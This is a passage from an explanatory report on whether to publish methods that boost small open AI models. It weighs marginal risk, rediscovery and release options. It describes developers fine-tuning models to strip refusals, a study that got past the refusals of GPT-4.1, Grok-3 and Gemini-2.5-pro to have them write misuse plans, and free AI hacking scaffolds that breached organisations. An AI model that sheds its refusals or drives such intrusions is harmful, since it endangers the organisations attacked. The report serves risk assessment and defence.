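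A misuser at home is waiting for a better open model, so the pace at which open models improve is more relevant. Epoch AI's score for the best open model rose from 146.5 at the start of December 2025 to 151.6 in late April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. At that pace, a 3-point gain would take nearly three months. The group could reasonably report a range of six weeks to three months.

Small models may follow a different curve. In Puri's measurements for RAND, the size needed for a given modest score shrank about tenfold in a year. If that trend still holds, a method that makes a model perform like one k times larger brings access forward by

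12 × log₁₀(k) months

If a 9-billion-parameter model performs like one with 27 billion parameters, k is 3 and the method makes that performance available 5.7 months sooner. This applies only to people whose machines cannot hold the larger model. At 4 bits per parameter, the larger model takes 13.5 GB, so someone whose graphics card has enough memory can already download and run one. For them, the method makes nothing available sooner unless it also improves the larger model.

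All of these figures depend on several assumptions:

- The gain of 3 points is real. No one has measured it, and the uncertainty range for a typical model on the index is about 10 points wide.
- Harmful abilities rise with the general score. The index averages many skills, while ten attempts and a checker help mostly where checking is easy. On Anthropic's program-takeover test, GLM-5.2 scored zero and its successor GLM-5.3 scored 4%, so a small general gain could matter a great deal or not at all.
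- Developers keep releasing open weights at the same pace. If a government or a leading developer stopped the releases, the method could bring an ability forward by years.
- Nobody else publishes an equivalent method. If another group would do so in a month, then publishing now brings access forward by one month at most.
- Misusers adopt the method at once. The criminals who discussed local models on forums struggled to run them at all, which makes the real effect smaller.

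How much six weeks matters depends on what defenders would do with it. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can find and repair flaws before others can exploit them with open ones. If the lag is four months, six weeks is more than a third of it. Losing that time would be serious if the method gave the best open models a real advantage in hacking, but trivial if it only helped a 9-billion-parameter model with school mathematics.

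### How developers have applied the comparison

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b against a fixed limit, its "High" capability threshold. The company says it also made a marginal comparison before the release, asking whether the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

In their tests, Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then trained the model as that attacker might. One round of training rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its other abilities. For biology, they added specialist data and practice with a web browser, and for hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag exercises.

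In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four evaluations and did worse on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The altered model was generally the most capable open model in the comparison. But when Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss as released and without a browser, another open model scored at or near its level on most evaluations. In hacking, the extra training made little difference. Every version scored below o3, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

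Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to biological risk but would not significantly advance the frontier. That conclusion is fairly cautious, because they gave extra training to their own model but not to the open models they compared it with. An attacker could have improved those models too, so the true difference was probably smaller than the measured one.

The study also tested inference-time methods, which added little. Taking the most common of several answers did not improve the biology scores, and having the model propose several next steps and choose one raised its hacking scores only slightly. Wallace and colleagues estimated from repeated attempts that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises. They thought this would be practical for an attacker searching open-source code in private but would probably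 deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. They did not report trying prompt refinement, which gave the largest gain in Wei and colleagues' tests, so their results do not show that inference-time methods in general are harmless.

Thinking Machines assessed its first open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in a similar way. Its report *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of test. Company staff tested the models' dangerous knowledge, potential for misuse with tools, and responses to harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release. Scale AI looked at general misuse, Handshake AI at vulnerable users, FAR.AI at weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research at signs that a model might scheme or sabotage. The company also made fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests and ran them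 through its weapons and hacking tests.

None of these tests found an ability materially beyond those of existing open models, and Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. It called a finding that a model does not advance the frontier "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether the models' ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising them, would make already possible harms easier to cause.

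This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's. The post gives no scores and does not name the models used for comparison, so readers cannot check how close the results were. The fine-tuning removed refusals but did not train the models to be better at harmful tasks, so it simulates a less determined attacker. The post also argues that models of "comparable or greater strength" are already downloadable. That is a good reason to think one release changes little, but any developer close behind the leader could make the same argument.

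### Small increments and a rising baseline

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each release in a long series can pass the comparison while the total risk rises, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that successive open models could reach high or critical levels of risk "even without any clear step change improvements".

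Epoch AI's scores contain a real sequence of this kind.

| Open-weight model | Released | Score | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 1.7 |

A rule allowing any model within 2 points of the best open one would have allowed all of these models, although the last scored 5 points above the first. Each increase is well within the index's margin of error, which makes it even harder for a developer to notice that its own release matters.

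Methods can accumulate in the same way, and there are far more papers than models. If a small model succeeds at some task 2% of the time and each of ten papers multiplies that rate by 1.2, the rate rises to about 12%, though no single paper would look alarming. In practice the total would probably be lower, because many of these methods correct the same mistakes.

Supporters of the marginal comparison can reply that it still gives the right answer about a single decision, because withholding the group's paper protects nobody if a misuser can already download something better. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, similarly argues that attackers already have open models only a few months behind the closed ones, so restrictions on leading models mostly deprive defenders, who are more numerous and have more computing power. On this view, the rising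 baseline is harmless as long as defences improve with it. Saxe points out that AI tools for deceiving people have been available for years without transforming crime.

Later events have cast doubt on that view. In late October 2026, a wave of critical flaws became public within days, and people began to call it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Lambert also saw the rush to repair the flaws as a sign that the system was working, though the people repairing them were overstretched. Counting disclosed flaws is not enough to decide whether the earlier view still holds, because a flaw that defenders find and repair first is a success for them.

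One remedy is a cumulative limit on the improvement from all papers published after a reference date. A funder or conference could choose the date and have every author compare against the models and methods that were public then, so that small improvements add up. But thousands of independent authors contribute to the total, and whoever publishes just after it reaches the limit would alone be restricted for everyone's contributions. Holding back that paper would also achieve little if earlier papers had already enabled the harm. A cumulative limit is therefore more useful to institutions that can influence many releases, such as funders and governments, than to a single research group.

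Another remedy is a fixed capability threshold, like the one OpenAI applied to gpt-oss. The developer decides in advance which abilities would be too dangerous to release and tests for them regardless of what others have published. This catches even a small improvement if it crosses the threshold. A method should be tested on the strongest open model as well as the small one, because a modest gain is most likely to push the strongest model over a threshold. At the price AISI gives for GLM-5.2, ten runs of a simulated network attack would cost about $460, which a university group could afford.

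A threshold with fixed wording can still become harder to reach as other models improve, if it compares a model with what people already have. OpenAI's "High" level in biology requires that a model give novices meaningful "counterfactual" help, meaning help they could not otherwise get. If other open models already provide that help, a new one could stay below the threshold for that reason alone. To avoid this, the threshold has to specify a fixed comparison, such as a novice with a search engine and no AI.

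A threshold also stops being useful once open models have passed it. A group that tested its method on GLM-5.3 might find that the model can already build working exploits without it. Under the threshold, the group could then publish no further improvements, even those that mainly help defenders, while under the marginal comparison it could publish nearly all of them. The group would do better to estimate how much the method improves exploit-building and how soon the next open model would match that gain.

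## Weighing the arguments for and against publication

Suppose the hypothetical university group estimates that its method would give people with home computers some harmful ability six weeks sooner. That estimate of marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to publish, because the paper would also help people who mean no harm, including some who defend others against attack. Computer security researchers, biologists and cryptographers debated these trade-offs long before AI researchers did, and AI researchers have borrowed many of their arguments.

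### Cheap, private tools for defenders and poorer institutions

Better small models most help people who cannot pay for a leading model or are not allowed to send their data to one. These include universities with little computing power and the security teams that Tse and colleagues describe, which search for flaws on their own machines. Rainone and colleagues' code-repair method trains only a small set of added parameters, which takes less memory than ordinary fine-tuning.

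Even sceptics of disclosure accept much of the case for openness. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) write that most of the broader consequences of scientific openness are beneficial, listing economic growth, scientific progress and greater civilian control over science. They leave these out of their analysis, which covers only security.

However, poorer institutions can also be victims. CyberStrikeAI is a free program in which AI agents probe a network for weaknesses, meant for testing systems with the owner's permission. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky found attackers using it against educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. A school without security staff gains little from a free tool for finding flaws, because somebody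 has to run it and fix what it finds. So the argument is strong for everyday work such as coding or summarising private records, but weaker for defence, where most of the benefit goes to organisations that already employ specialists.

### Better tests of open models

Anyone who tests a model for dangerous abilities needs to know which methods people might use to misuse it. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b with the inference-time methods it knew about. If someone had a much better method and kept it secret, the results would have understated the model's abilities, and OpenAI could not have known. By contrast, any evaluator can now use the five ways of improving a hacking agent that Wei and colleagues published.

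Instead of publishing its method, the group could send it to evaluators privately. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers can circulate some knowledge only among scientists. This would work for a few government institutes and large companies, but the leaderboard that Puri used for RAND lists more than 5,000 open models. The group could not brief all their developers in confidence, and a method known to that many people would not stay secret for long. The need for testing is a good reason to tell the main evaluators first, but it justifies full publication only if many other developers would run the tests.

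### Less concentrated power

If only a few companies know how to get the most out of AI, they gain an advantage over everyone else. Publication spreads the knowledge, but it does not necessarily reduce the advantage. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model, in which performance p depends on the money i that a developer invests in training:

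p = f(i)

Better algorithms and cheaper chips have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any given investment yields better performance, so a developer who still spent $1,000 in 2021 could train a better classifier than in 2017. Smaller developers therefore gain abilities they couldn't afford before, while the largest investors move further ahead and usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones.

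The leaders lose their advantage when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra investment barely improves them and others can catch up.

Pilz and colleagues modelled training efficiency rather than inference-time methods, but the results from Liu and colleagues described earlier show the same two effects. Reward models raised the mathematics scores of both a 1-billion-parameter model and a 72-billion-parameter model and narrowed the gap between them from 58 points to 20, partly because the larger model had less room to improve.

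Whether the leaders' continued advantage protects anyone depends on the type of harm. Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies with the best models could find software flaws before others can exploit them using weaker models. They doubt that this works in biology, where even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. In fraud, once a small model can write a message that fools an accountant, a better model elsewhere does not make that message less convincing.

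The case for publishing is stronger when companies keep their own methods secret. Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that leading developers had become reluctant to publish their advances, which then spread only through leaks, staff changing jobs or independent discovery. These companies can use everything universities publish as well as their own secret methods. If universities stopped publishing too, the companies would lose one source of ideas, but small developers would lose much of their access to new methods. However, publishing also spreads dangerous abilities along with useful ones.

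### Whether others would find the method anyway

Authors often argue that withholding a method achieves nothing because somebody else will soon discover it. Two master's students at Brown University made this point by rebuilding GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI had initially released only in part. For inference-time methods, OpenAI's o1 is a better test of this argument because OpenAI withheld the method itself.

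OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024. The model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and its accuracy rises as it uses more computing. OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning but not how. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well, and described how it had trained it. At the end of that month, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, published the simplest recipe they could find for similar behaviour:

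1. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and an answer for each.
2. They removed badly formatted questions and any that two existing open models could already solve. From the rest they chose 1,000 questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning.
3. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, slightly above the usual size of a small model, on these 1,000 examples.
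4. While the finished model ran, they controlled how long it reasoned. They could cut the reasoning off at a limit, or add the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop, which made it continue and sometimes correct itself. They called this "budget forcing".

The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. At the rate Wei and colleagues paid, that would cost less than $32, not counting the many trial runs or the use of Gemini. An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 example answers as correct, so the model probably learned a style of reasoning more than new facts.

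The table shows accuracy in percent on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and on doctoral-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 after fine-tuning | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
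| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

On the 30-problem AIME, fine-tuning raised the number of correct answers from 8 to 15, and budget forcing added two more. s1 beat o1-preview in mathematics but scored well below it in science. It came within two points of the full o1 on MATH-500 but scored far below it on the other two tests.

A later analysis cast doubt on the inference-time part of the recipe. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested the parts of the recipe separately on s1 and four other models. Muennighoff and colleagues had shown that accuracy rose steadily as the model reasoned for longer. Wu found that most of this curve came from forcing the model to answer before it had finished reasoning. Models without the recipe's fine-tuning produced the same kind of curve.

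Adding "Wait" did much less. After two additions, three models' average AIME scores rose by 1.7 to 3.3 percentage points, and a fourth model's stayed at 77.8%. Most answers did not change. s1 itself sometimes switched between right and wrong answers, improving after the fourth "Wait" and getting worse after the fifth. Without a good verifier, a user would not know when to stop adding "Wait".

So the o1 case only partly supports the claim about rediscovery. Withholding the method delayed a comparable open model by about four months. But DeepSeek was well funded and used millions of training samples, and OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked and named its main technique. Muennighoff and colleagues report that none of the many other attempts, including tree search and teams of agents, had openly reproduced o1's steady improvement with more computing. Their own method relied on reasoning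 copied from a Gemini model, so it is an example of imitating an existing model, not of independent discovery.

The hypothetical group's selection rule is much simpler than o1's training, and another university could well find it within months. A criminal who uses models but does no research probably would not find it, so if the group withheld the rule, the criminal would have to wait for someone else to publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should not count the chance that someone else will publish, because every author could use the same excuse. They propose asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

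This question suits a conference or funder, whose rules apply to many authors, better than it suits one group acting alone. If a rival will post the same method next month, withholding it protects people for a month at most. But early rediscovery also reduces the benefits of publishing, since defenders would get the method from the rival too. An author therefore cannot consistently argue both that a paper adds no risk because the idea is obvious and that it gives defenders something they urgently need.

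### Checking published results

Wu, an independent researcher, could analyse s1 because Muennighoff and colleagues had released its outputs along with the model, data and code. Such checks improve risk estimates as well as the science. Someone who trusted the original curve might have concluded that adding one word makes open models steadily more capable, when the real effect was small and unreliable. Other studies made similar errors, such as leaving judge calls uncounted or using weak baselines. These errors are common enough that unchecked results are a poor basis for deciding what is dangerous.

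Checking does not always require releasing everything, though. Wu used the recorded outputs from s1 but generated new ones for the other models, using the simple additions described in the paper. For a method with serious security uses, the group could publish its results on harmless tasks and let selected reviewers check the rest. But people like Wu, who belong to no institution, might never be selected.

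### Published scaffolds in attackers' hands

The main argument against publication is that attackers will use the work and publication cannot be undone. In 2025, the evidence that attackers would use such work was thin. HexStrike AI, a free scaffold for security testing, let language models operate more than 150 security tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation* reported that in September 2025 the security company Check Point saw people on criminal forums discussing how to use HexStrike AI against three newly disclosed flaws in Citrix networking products. Check Point believed such a tool could cut the time needed to build an attack from days or weeks to under ten minutes.

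Discussion on a forum does not prove that an intrusion took place. SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* (2025) also notes that attackers had exploited at least one of the flaws before Citrix disclosed it, so exploiting that flaw did not require HexStrike. The OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, nevertheless states that attackers' use of the tool "directly led" to exploitation. The entry links to a news article headed "Crims boast of using HexStrike AI against Citrix bugs", but boasts are weak evidence that the tool caused the exploitation.

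Much stronger evidence came a year later. Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, describes an investigation by Unit 42, the research arm of security company Palo Alto Networks. In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers used a free scaffold called Cairn for 25 operations against at least 19 organisations. They gained access or took data at 10 of them, often after typing little more than a target's web address and a one-line goal. At a US teachers' union, the scaffold logged access to more than a million member records. Unit 42 believes one person or a small team ran all the operations.

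ARTEX, another free scaffold, spread further. A Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026. The FBI found that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, and that the tool lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations against several targets at once (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). The security company CrowdStrike saw one group use it against more than 200 organisations in 11 days (Sabin, 2026, *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*). In early December, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

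Withdrawing the tools did not stop their use. ARTEX's developer removed the code from the hosting site GitHub on 8 October, after the abuse became known. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and security testers, and news coverage of the attacks probably attracted new users, but the figures show that plenty of copies remained in circulation. ThreatBook, which had bought CyberStrikeAI in September, withdrew it on 30 November. By then users had made more than 1,300 copies of the project on GitHub, and some independent copies remained online.

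If the group is unsure whether to publish, it has a reason to delay, because it can publish the method later but cannot withdraw it once it is public. But honest users go without the method in the meantime, so the argument for delay is strongest when a few months of testing could settle the doubt.

These cases also support the claim that a method can improve models people already have. The attackers ran the same scaffold on three open-weight models, using GLM 5.2 in 13 operations, DeepSeek V4 Flash in eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro in four. They seem to have switched to Pro when Flash failed against a target. ARTEX accepts nearly any model, so it also improves whenever somebody releases a better one. But some methods do not improve every model. Adding "Wait", for example, did not change the performance of one of Wu's models.

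The group should be careful about applying this evidence to its own case. Cairn and ARTEX are finished programs built for breaking into systems, while the group has a general rule for choosing among ten attempts. The attackers also relied mainly on large or hosted models. GLM 5.2, the model Cairn's users ran most often, is far too large for a laptop. Unit 42 concluded that automation had increased the number of attacks but not their sophistication. The attackers had also added their own tools to Cairn, and in one case gave it shared passwords collected beforehand.

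Nobody appears to have counted the flaws that defenders found and repaired with the same scaffolds, so we cannot conclude from the attacks alone that publishing the scaffolds did more harm than good. Sabin reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thinks automated attacks produce a lot of suspicious activity and may be easier to detect. But Hultquist adds that thieves may need only enough time to take something valuable, and that companies that respond to break-ins are so busy that some turn cases away.

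### Harms without a patch

People who favour disclosure often compare it to the handling of software vulnerabilities, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the maker, wait for a repair and then publish. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, used this comparison in 2019 to defend the full release of a text generator. A team at the University of Washington made a similar case for releasing Grover, a model it built to write fake news so that others could study and detect it.

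Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the comparison is misleading, because publishing a flaw helps defenders only under certain conditions. They set out what to compare on each side. For attackers, the effect of publication depends on:

- whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing of it from each other;
- whether they would read and understand the publication;
- how much more they would need before they could cause harm;
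- whether they could turn defensive knowledge, such as the design of a detector, into a better attack.

How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many more people would work on it after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt that solution.

Publishing software flaws does well on this test. Others would often find the flaw anyway, a programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines. Few other fields have all these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building. Some viruses have no vaccine, and a better understanding of how to enrich uranium does not help anyone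 build better shelters against nuclear attack.

AI misuse often exploits normal social behaviour, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, and society would lose something useful if they stopped. A detector might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls and deal with false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. The Grover team found that when they removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

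Publication most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A state intelligence service could probably invent the group's selection rule on its own, and a casual fraudster could not implement it from a paper, so publishing it would most help people with skills between theirs. Releasing ready-made code would extend the zone to less skilled people, while the most capable attackers could rebuild the code from the paper anyway.

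Shevlane and Dafoe conclude tentatively that publication will worsen security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their argument is theoretical, does not estimate the fraction, and dates from 2020, before language models could do much security work. A method that helps a model find software flaws is closer than voice fraud to the cases where they think publication helps security, because someone can patch the flaws it finds.

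But even software patches do not spread as easily as the argument assumes. Cairn's users succeeded mostly by exploiting weaknesses that the victims could have fixed but hadn't, including default passwords and flaws that had been public for years. So the same selection rule could favour defenders at a company that updates its systems promptly, attackers at one that doesn't, and fraudsters almost everywhere.

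### Turning papers into misuse proposals

Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is somewhat reassuring for researchers who publish technical papers, because many criminals would never read one or understand it. Language models could weaken that protection by reading papers for them. Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, tested whether models could turn ordinary research into plans for misuse.

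They chose 51 recent papers on language processing, published through the Association for Computational Linguistics, in five areas, including text generation, interpretability and fairness. They got past the refusals of GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and Gemini-2.5-pro and had each model write one misuse proposal per paper, 153 in all. For example, GPT-4.1 developed a proposal for covert manipulation from a paper on measuring bias in language models. Each model then scored all the proposals from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, feasibility and technical soundness.

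| Model that scored the proposals | Range of average overall scores |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.39 to 4.48 |
| Grok-3 | 3.96 to 4.09 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 3.54 to 3.79 |

The high scores reflect how the models judge more than how dangerous the proposals are. GPT-4.1 gave nearly every proposal about the same score and, unlike the other two models, missed that one proposal never named its dataset. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that models are not yet reliable judges of misuse and that people need to assess the risk. Nobody carried out any of the proposals, so their feasibility is untested.

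Hashemi and colleagues selected all 51 papers for their potential for misuse, so the results cannot show how much of published research is open to it. They also had no comparison group of proposals written without a paper. In a pilot, a model produced a proposal from a harmful question that the researchers had supplied. If a model can do as well without the paper, the paper added nothing. The study shows that models will write plausible plans for misuse once someone has disabled their refusals, but not that publishing the 51 papers made misuse easier.

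For inference-time methods, the more relevant risk is that a model could turn the description into working code. Coding models can already do much of this, so publishing a description is now closer to publishing a program. The group could test this by checking whether someone without machine-learning experience can get the method running using the draft and an ordinary coding model.

### Facts that should tip the balance

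General arguments cannot decide a particular case, because both sides are right about some methods. Four facts about the method itself matter most.

The first is generality. Rainone and colleagues' method works on faulty programs that come with tests, needs fine-tuning, and made their largest model worse, so there are few ways to misuse it. A scaffold that improves nearly any model on nearly any computer task has far more uses, good and bad, and its developers can't foresee them all. Generality increases the benefits as well as the risks, so it isn't a reason for secrecy by itself, but it does mean the group needs to test more kinds of task before it can be confident.

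Ease of rediscovery determines how long the effects of publication last. A rough estimate of the effect on security is

months brought forward × (harm that defenders prevent per month − harm that attackers add per month)

Suppose, with invented figures, that publication makes the method available six weeks earlier, and that each month attackers use it to cause $200,000 of extra damage while defenders use it to prevent $150,000. The net loss is $75,000. If another group were going to publish the same method in two weeks, the loss would be about $25,000. Rediscovery can reduce the loss but can't turn it into a gain. The researchers would still have to compare the loss with benefits outside security, such as better coding tools for people who can't afford a large model.

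Whether the figure in brackets is positive depends on the method's defensive value. The group should ask who would use the method for defence, whether they could act on what it finds, and whether they would get the method even if it weren't published. A tool that finds flaws in widely used software has high defensive value if the software's maker can repair them for everyone at once. Defensive value is low for a tool that makes messages more persuasive, since choosing the best of 12 replies does little to help the recipient.

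The more severe the worst plausible use, the surer the group needs to be before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that higher stakes amplify the effect of disclosure in either direction. But a mistake that leads to more spam is less serious than one that helps somebody cause an epidemic, and the group can't withdraw the method in either case. A use should count as plausible only if tests on suitable proxies support the possibility, because one can imagine a way for almost any general improvement to contribute to a catastrophe.

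On the evidence so far, the hypothetical selection rule is general, fairly easy to rediscover and of some use to defenders. The worst harms it could plausibly cause are more break-ins at organisations with poorly maintained systems and somewhat better fraud. This favours publishing at least the written description. That conclusion would change if tests showed that the rule let a leading open model build working exploits it could not build before. To justify publication, the group would then need strong evidence that defenders could use the extra ability faster than attackers, and the possibility that someone else might publish the rule next month would not be enough.

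## Choosing what to release, to whom and when

If the hypothetical group publishes the written description of its selection rule, it still has to decide what to do with the code, the checker and the test records. It can release each separately, to different people and at different times. The right choice depends on what the group has built, as two invented versions of the method illustrate. The general version is the rule for choosing among ten attempts, with test suites or an ordinary second model as the checker. The flaw-finding version uses the same rule but comes with a verifier the group has trained to tell flawed code from sound code.

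### The parts of a method

A method can have up to six parts: the idea, general code, prompts tuned to a task, a trained verifier, a scaffold with tools, and logs of harmful test runs.

A competent programmer who knows only the idea could probably write a working version of a simple selection rule in a day. Releasing general code that makes ten attempts and collects the scores saves that programmer only the day. Withholding the code mostly delays people who cannot program, and coding models can increasingly write it for them.

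Finding a good prompt for a specific task takes trial and error, but a model can do much of the searching, as in Wei and colleagues' hacking tests. Anyone with practice tasks could therefore recreate much of a tuned prompt's value in a day.

A trained verifier takes longer to rebuild, perhaps weeks, because someone has to collect examples and train a model on them. It can also provide most of the gain in accuracy, as the reward models did in Liu and colleagues' mathematics tests.

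In the earlier example, an ordinary checker raises about 1,000 false alarms on a program with 10,000 functions, five of them flawed. If the verifier trained for the flaw-finding version catches all five but wrongly flags only one sound function in 1,000, it raises about ten false alarms, and one report in three is real. This would correct the main weakness that AISLE's tests exposed.

An attacker could also filter out false alarms by running the software to test each report. At five minutes of machine time per report, testing would take three and a half days without the verifier and 75 minutes with it. The attacker could wait that long for one program, but 100 programs would take nearly a year without the verifier and about five days with it.

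A finished scaffold such as Cairn helps the least skilled people most. A skilled programmer could build a rough scaffold in a day, but one that installs itself and recovers from errors takes much longer.

A misuser can train a model on logs of successful harmful runs. These logs help more when success is rare, because when it is common, anyone with the model can produce similar ones. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, collecting as many logs as Wei and colleagues trained on takes about 33,000 attempts, or 15 days on the home machine described earlier. The group should therefore be most careful with logs of rare successes.

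Other people can also benefit from a part that the group keeps on its own server. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model, and that the risk is much lower if they receive only a specific output, such as a patch. The group could likewise run its verifier itself and send out only reports of flaws. It would have to send them only to the software's maintainers, because an attacker could also use a report of an unrepaired flaw.

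### Six options

| Option | Cost to science | How long it is likely to hold | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | None | It restricts nothing, and nobody can undo it | Attackers succeed with the method where they failed before |
| Delay with notice to defenders | A wait of weeks or months | Until the announced date, unless someone else publishes first | Attackers use the method before defenders have acted on the notice |
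| Staged release | Readers cannot fully check early results | Weeks or months for each part | Someone rebuilds the next part before its release |
| Access on application | Researchers without an institution may not qualify | Months with a few users, less with many | A copy or a login turns up outside the approved group |
| Results without the recipe | Few people can check the claim or build on it | Until someone works out the recipe, which took about four months for OpenAI's o1 | Another team reports a matching result |
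| No publication | Others lose the method and any warning it contains | Until rediscovery or theft | The same method appears elsewhere |

Rediscovery and leaks limit all the restrictions. Let r be the chance in any month that someone else publishes an equivalent, q the chance in any month that a particular approved person leaks the material, and n the number of approved people. Then

chance of lasting t months = [(1 − r)(1 − q)^n]^t

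Suppose r is 10% and q is 0.1%. With ten approved people, the restriction has a 71% chance of lasting three months and a 25% chance of lasting a year. With 200 people, the chances fall to 40% and 3%. These inputs are invented, and the formula treats people as independent, although one badly secured institution could expose everything its staff can reach. Still, the example shows why a group should approve few people and plan for the restriction to last months.

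### GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and disinformation, according to The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019). It also withheld the code and training data at first, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

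OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest model to larger ones. Its six-month follow-up, *GPT-2* (2019), lists models with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. Between stages, OpenAI worked with partners to study possible misuse, and it published a standard legal agreement for organisations that wanted to share models with each other. In August, OpenAI still planned to release the largest version within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model could change the plan.

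OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November 2019 and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence that releasing the model in stages helped, because the delay may have prevented misuse or there may have been little to prevent. OpenAI also could not see what people did with copies on their own machines, so it could have missed some misuse.

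By then the last delay offered very little protection. The Brown University students had already rebuilt GPT-2, and OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August. It kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release. That was reasonable for an experiment in publishing, but a group whose only aim is to reduce misuse should stop waiting once an equivalent model is public.

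GPT-2 came in four sizes, so OpenAI could release a weak version and watch what happened before releasing a stronger one. A selection rule has no weak version, because anyone who can apply it to three attempts can apply it to ten. The group can stage the release only by splitting the method into parts, for example by publishing the description first and the trained verifier later. Misuse of the rule alone would then show little about what people might do with the verifier.

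The group can still copy OpenAI's practice of saying in advance what would change the plan, preferably in more specific terms than "misuse", which is hard to act on. It could commit to holding back the verifier if outside testers find that it lets a small model locate serious flaws that free scanning tools miss.

### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

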